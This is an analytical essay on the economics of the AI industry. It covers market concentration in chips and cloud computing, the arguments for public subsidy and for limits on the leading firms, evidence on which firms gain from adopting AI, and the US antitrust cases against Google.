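The economies of scale that Jacobides and colleagues described are much easier to find in computing. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The 2026 sum would have paid for 220 of the most expensive data centres that Jacobides and colleagues mentioned in 2021. Few newcomers could raise that much, although the five firms are spending it partly to compete with one another.

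In 2023 the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Spending since then may have changed both shares, and a share of the whole cloud market is only a rough guide to AI computing. Still, Nvidia's share fits poorly with the 2021 paper's description of "significant competition" in chips, although the paper did name Nvidia as the leader.

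### Do the cloud firms control the model developers?

Most model developers need more computing power than they own, so many have made deals with cloud companies, which may invest in a developer as well as rent computers to it. These deals could leave the developer dependent on the cloud company. The OECD worries that preferential partnerships will give a few companies a lasting advantage. A cloud company that also sells its own models could favour them, bundle them with its other products or make it hard for customers to leave. A developer that falls out with its supplier might lose access to computing power and to customers.

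Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees an efficient division of labour in which cloud companies supply money and computing and developers supply ideas. Barnett found that, at the end of 2025, developers typically worked with several platforms and their deals were mostly non-exclusive. This makes it harder for a cloud company to shut out a competitor, because the developer can take its business elsewhere. Business customers also spread their risk. Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders and found companies using several AI suppliers at once.

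I find Barnett persuasive on exclusion, but less so on who ends up with the money. A developer that can move from Amazon to Microsoft is not locked in to either, but it must still rent from one of a few companies, most of which buy chips from Nvidia. If those suppliers can charge high prices, they may collect much of what the developer earns without refusing to serve anyone. To settle the question, we would need the prices in these contracts and evidence of how often developers actually switch.

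### Jacobides's later view

Jacobides has since emphasized the suppliers more. He compares AI to a gold rush in *How disruptive will AI really be?*, London Business School's undated account of a class he taught. He says the people making money are "those selling the shovels and the spades", and names Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure cloud business. In London Business School's *AI is an ecosystem, not a technology, says Michael Jacobides*, also undated, he adds energy suppliers to the winners and expresses concern about the concentration of power.

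This partly agrees with the 2021 paper, which already predicted that cloud companies would profit as other firms used more AI. But Nvidia and the energy suppliers profit by selling something scarce, whether or not they use much AI themselves. Their gains don't come from a search engine or an online shop that AI improves.

Jacobides also says that generative AI was unusual because its developers built it to see what was possible and then had to look for uses. He exaggerates a little, since Google's researchers first tested the transformer on translation, a service Google already offered. But he is right that the source of the money has changed. In the 2021 account, AI paid for itself by improving products that were already profitable. In his later account, much of the money comes from investors who expect future profits, so demand for chips and computing could fall quickly if they lost confidence.

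## Does AI need public money, or limits on the firms that lead it?

### The case for subsidy

The usual argument for spending public money on AI is older than the AI industry. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) that a market economy invests too little in technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip.

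One of their examples is the electric motor, which supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80% by 1930. Small electric motors made energy cheaper and also let factory owners arrange machines to suit the work. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so the machines that needed the most power had to be close to it. Motor makers earned nothing from the better layout beyond the price of the motors.

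Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe this as two linked decisions. The supplier chooses the quality of the technology, *z*. Each industry that buys it chooses how far to develop its own products and methods, *T*, and tries to make the following as large as possible:

π(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here π is what the industry earns, w is the price it pays the supplier, and C is the cost of its own research. The main assumption is that a higher *z* makes it more worthwhile to raise *T*, as better motors made it more worthwhile to redesign a factory. The supplier also earns more from improving *z* when its customers have raised *T*. Each side ignores what its research is worth to the other, so both do too little research.

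No single price solves the problem. If the supplier charges only what a motor costs to make, it cannot pay for research. If it charges each customer everything the motor is worth, the customer has no reason to redesign the factory. Each new industry that buys motors also gives the supplier more reason to improve them for every customer.

A subsidy is one possible answer, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were cautious about policy. They warned that if a government lets suppliers keep more of the benefit, it also changes what customers can earn from their own research. They also thought a large, dependable buyer could get both sides to invest. The US Defense Department did this for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, but so did two private companies, IBM and the Bell System.

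### Why the giants invest anyway

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon think that the large technology firms have mostly solved this problem for AI, because these firms use AI and also sell the computing it runs on. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, they therefore give the state a different task, "to stop too much power shifting from states to firms".

An invented example shows how far this reply holds. Suppose that two improvements in image recognition each cost 100 to develop. A large technology firm would use one in its own products to sort people's photos. The other detects crop diseases, and is worth little to that firm but a lot to farmers. Suppose also that a supplier can collect 25% of what an improvement is worth to other people.

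| | Value to the technology firm | Value to everyone else | What the technology firm gains | What a stand-alone supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo sorting** | 120 | 200 | 170 | 80 |
| **Crop diseases** | 20 | 300 | 95 | 80 |

The technology firm gains 120 from using the photo tool and 50 from selling it, so it pays the 100 to build it. A stand-alone supplier has no use for the tool and would collect only 25% of its total value of 320, or 80, so it does not invest. The crop tool is also worth 320 in total, but neither company builds it, because the technology firm would gain only 20 from using it and 75 from selling it, or 95 altogether, and the supplier would again collect 80.

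Jacobides and colleagues are therefore right about improvements that the giants need themselves. In the example, the technology firm invests whenever its own use accounts for about 27 of the 320. It still underinvests in uses further from its business. A grant of slightly more than 5 would get the crop tool built, while a grant for the photo tool would pay the firm for something it would do anyway. In practice, a government would struggle to tell these cases apart, and the firm would have every reason to claim that its projects needed a grant.

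The share of value a supplier can collect also matters. At about 31%, even the stand-alone supplier would cover its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money without owning a search engine or an online shop, presumably because investors expected them to keep enough of the value they created.

Drug discovery is one use of AI outside the giants' main business. According to *Online Appendix 1*, specialist AI companies with venture capital pioneered the new methods, although Google had a healthcare subsidiary. Drug companies including Bayer, Novartis and AstraZeneca then set up MELLODDY, a platform that pools their data anonymously. Private investors evidently saw enough profit in new drugs to pay for much of this work. But the appendix's source of information on MELLODDY is the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the drug industry that also spends public money. Work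 on crop diseases in poor countries would probably attract less private money.

### Who has gained from AI

In BCG's 2020 survey, more than half of companies were deploying AI, but only 11% reported significant financial benefits. Even among companies that had invested in AI infrastructure, staff and a strategy, only 21% did.

Some economists expect the benefits of AI to spread as companies reorganise around it. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon agree that companies have to reorganise but doubt that all of them will manage it. They expect some weaker companies to lose customers to stronger competitors, which would leave lasting inequality between firms.

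Their main statistical evidence was a 2020 draft of *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024). Babina and colleagues used job adverts to find which skills employers ask for alongside machine learning, then searched employees' CVs for the most closely related skills. This gave them the share of each company's staff who worked on AI. They compared the change in that share from 2010 to 2018 with sales growth at about 1,050 listed American companies outside the technology sector.

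The table shows how much more a company's sales grew when its share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ.

| Company's size at the start | 2020 draft | 2024 published version |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest third** | 17.3% | 20.4% |
| **Middle third** | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| **Smallest third** | 0.0% | −0.1% |

The estimate for the middle third is more than four times as high in the published version as in the draft, and the difference between the middle and largest thirds is now well within the margin of error. The draft suggested that AI mainly helped the largest companies, whereas the published version suggests that it helped all but the smallest. Even the smallest were listed companies, so the study provides no evidence about small private businesses such as family restaurants.

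Two other results make it less likely that companies hired more AI staff because they were already growing fast. Sales rose two to three years after the hiring, with no unusual growth beforehand. Companies that already recruited from universities strong in AI research later hired more AI workers and grew faster.

Babina and colleagues found no increase in productivity, and attribute the growth to new products. By contrast, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 listed American companies from 2011 to 2021 and estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at companies that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7% at those that did not. Their sample includes only innovative companies with patents and excludes finance, which may explain some of the disagreement.

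The small loss at non-adopters fits the prediction that weaker companies will fall behind. It also weakens the case for subsidising adoption, which depends on other companies benefiting too. An adopter may grow partly by taking customers from them. Acharya and colleagues estimate the gain for the whole economy at only 0.61%.

Both studies use data from before ChatGPT, which made AI much easier to try. The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. The proportion was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, by the small-business association ICSB, gives 2023 figures of 30.4% for large firms and 7% for small ones.

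The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew from about 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025, so ICSB concludes that small firms fell further behind. Over the same period, large firms went from being more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI to only three times as likely. Small firms' use grew faster in proportion, but from so low a base that the gap in percentage points still widened.

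AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among U.S. firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By May, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same American survey, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. The number of adopters is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have reorganised in the way that Jacobides and colleagues think necessary.

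A firm's size is also partly a sign of other advantages. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, studied 15 OECD countries and found that large firms' higher use of AI was not due to the industries they were in. Education, computing skills and existing digital technology were important, and young firms can have these too. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study in which larger firms and younger ones, particularly those founded around or after late 2022, led in AI use. A new firm can design its work around AI from the beginning instead of having to change how it already works.

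### What a government could do

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon raise several possible policies but do not recommend a programme. They describe an "arms race" in public funding, in which they say China aims to invest $150 billion by 2030. That figure is probably not planned spending, since their endnote on the Chinese plan gives $143 billion as the intended size of the country's AI market in 2030.

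Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon prefer targeted support to subsidising AI across the board. The adoption evidence suggests that this should often mean paying for skills. Euronews (2026) reports that, in a Eurostat survey of why European businesses do not use AI, the most telling answer from medium and large companies was a lack of technical expertise. Respondents also cited worries about compliance. EU policymakers are trying to simplify the rules on AI and data protection, which would help companies that have a use for AI but fear breaking the law much more than companies that have nobody to install the software.

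A government could also support alternative software libraries to make companies less dependent on the giants. In China, according to Jacobides and colleagues, the government instead encourages the giants to set up libraries so that small companies can use AI more cheaply. The appendix suggests that libraries help smaller firms by giving them some of the resources of larger ones. This applies to small firms with programmers, but a typical shop or builder doesn't have any. If Jacobides and colleagues are right that free software increases demand for computing, cloud companies would get part of the benefit of a public library.

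Public computing would deal with a different shortage. The paper cites Etchemendy and Li, who argued in 2020 for a national cloud service because American public researchers lacked the computing power and data for advanced work. Such a service would mainly help universities and could produce some of the tools that no company finds worth building. The government would still have to buy chips or rent computers, so Nvidia or the cloud companies would also gain.

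Requiring the leading firms to share their data would limit them more directly. One company can use data without leaving less for another, so sharing could help competitors at little direct cost. But it reduces the reward for collecting data and can conflict with privacy. A rule that stops Google from exploiting people's searches may also stop it from passing them to another company.

*Interoperability* means that products from different companies work together. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon expect regulators to consider it for cloud and edge computing, but their smart-home example shows how common standards could also help the giants. In December 2019, Google, Amazon and Apple joined the Zigbee Alliance to create a standard for smart-home devices. Jacobides and his co-authors thought such a standard would probably strengthen cloud companies at the expense of device makers. If any device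 works with any cloud, people can easily replace the device, so its maker has less bargaining power. A standard that let customers move their data and software between clouds would have the opposite effect.

The paper also suggests that competition law may need to consider ecosystems more. In a monopoly case, a court usually asks whether a company dominates a particular market, such as search. A large company's power may instead come from combining several businesses, or from buying a start-up before it becomes a competitor. A law that covered these cases would help independent companies, but courts would find it harder to tell an unfair combination from a convenient product.

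The paper's reasons for limiting the leading firms are economic and political. It does not discuss AI safety, and its appendix mentions ethical questions only briefly, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car goes wrong.

### The cases against Google

The American case over Google's search engine is the closest test so far of the data-access idea. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the U.S. District Court (2025) in Washington ordered it to share some user data, disclose information about its search index and supply search results and text adverts to competitors. The court rejected harsher proposals. The order lasts six years, and most of it was due to take effect by mid-2026 (PPC Land, *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*).

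Much depends on details such as how often Google hands over data, because a competitor that receives it rarely will learn about new searches too late. The U.S. District Court's *Order* on a later dispute describes a Technical Committee that advises on how often Google must share user data, how far competitors can rely on its search results and what the licences should contain. Google has objected to some of the government's plans for carrying out the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

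In late 2026 both sides were appealing in the Google search monopoly case. Google argues that it won by having a better product, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its claim that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The states that sued alongside the federal government want a stronger remedy that would end the payments that make Google the default search engine on phones, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The government and the states filed their latest brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), on 21 October. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December.

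The data would help other search engines, and probably developers of chatbots that search the web. WLF's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), a summary of a legal group's brief supporting Google's appeal, objects that the judgment reaches markets for generative AI that the court never ruled on. The government proved its case only for search, but search data may also be useful in a neighbouring market, which makes competition law difficult to apply to an ecosystem.

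The case also bears on the paper's claim that control of users' data made the giants possible. If competitors receive the data and still gain few users, the data were probably less important than Google's brand, its engineers or its payments to phone makers. If they gain users, the result will be harder to interpret, because chatbots are also changing how people search.

The remedy in a second case, over the technology that places adverts on websites, is closer to interoperability. A federal judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's business and instead limited its ability to favour its own services, as Law360 reported in *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Google must open up its technology, which should help competing advertising companies and perhaps the websites that sell space. The government might still appeal for a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial'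 Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Limits like these could reduce investment in AI if the paper is right about why the giants invest. In the earlier example, suppose that competition forces the technology firm to charge advertisers less, so that the photo tool is worth 40 to it instead of 120. The firm would then gain only 90 in total from a tool that costs 100 to build, so the firm would not build it, though advertisers would still pay less. Competition can also increase investment, since a firm that might lose its customers has more reason to improve its products. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the firm's profit was at risk to begin with.

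Neither case deals with chips or rented computing, which remained much more concentrated than the market for models. A chatbot developer that receives Google's search data will still need computers to run its models, and Google is one of the few companies it could rent them from.
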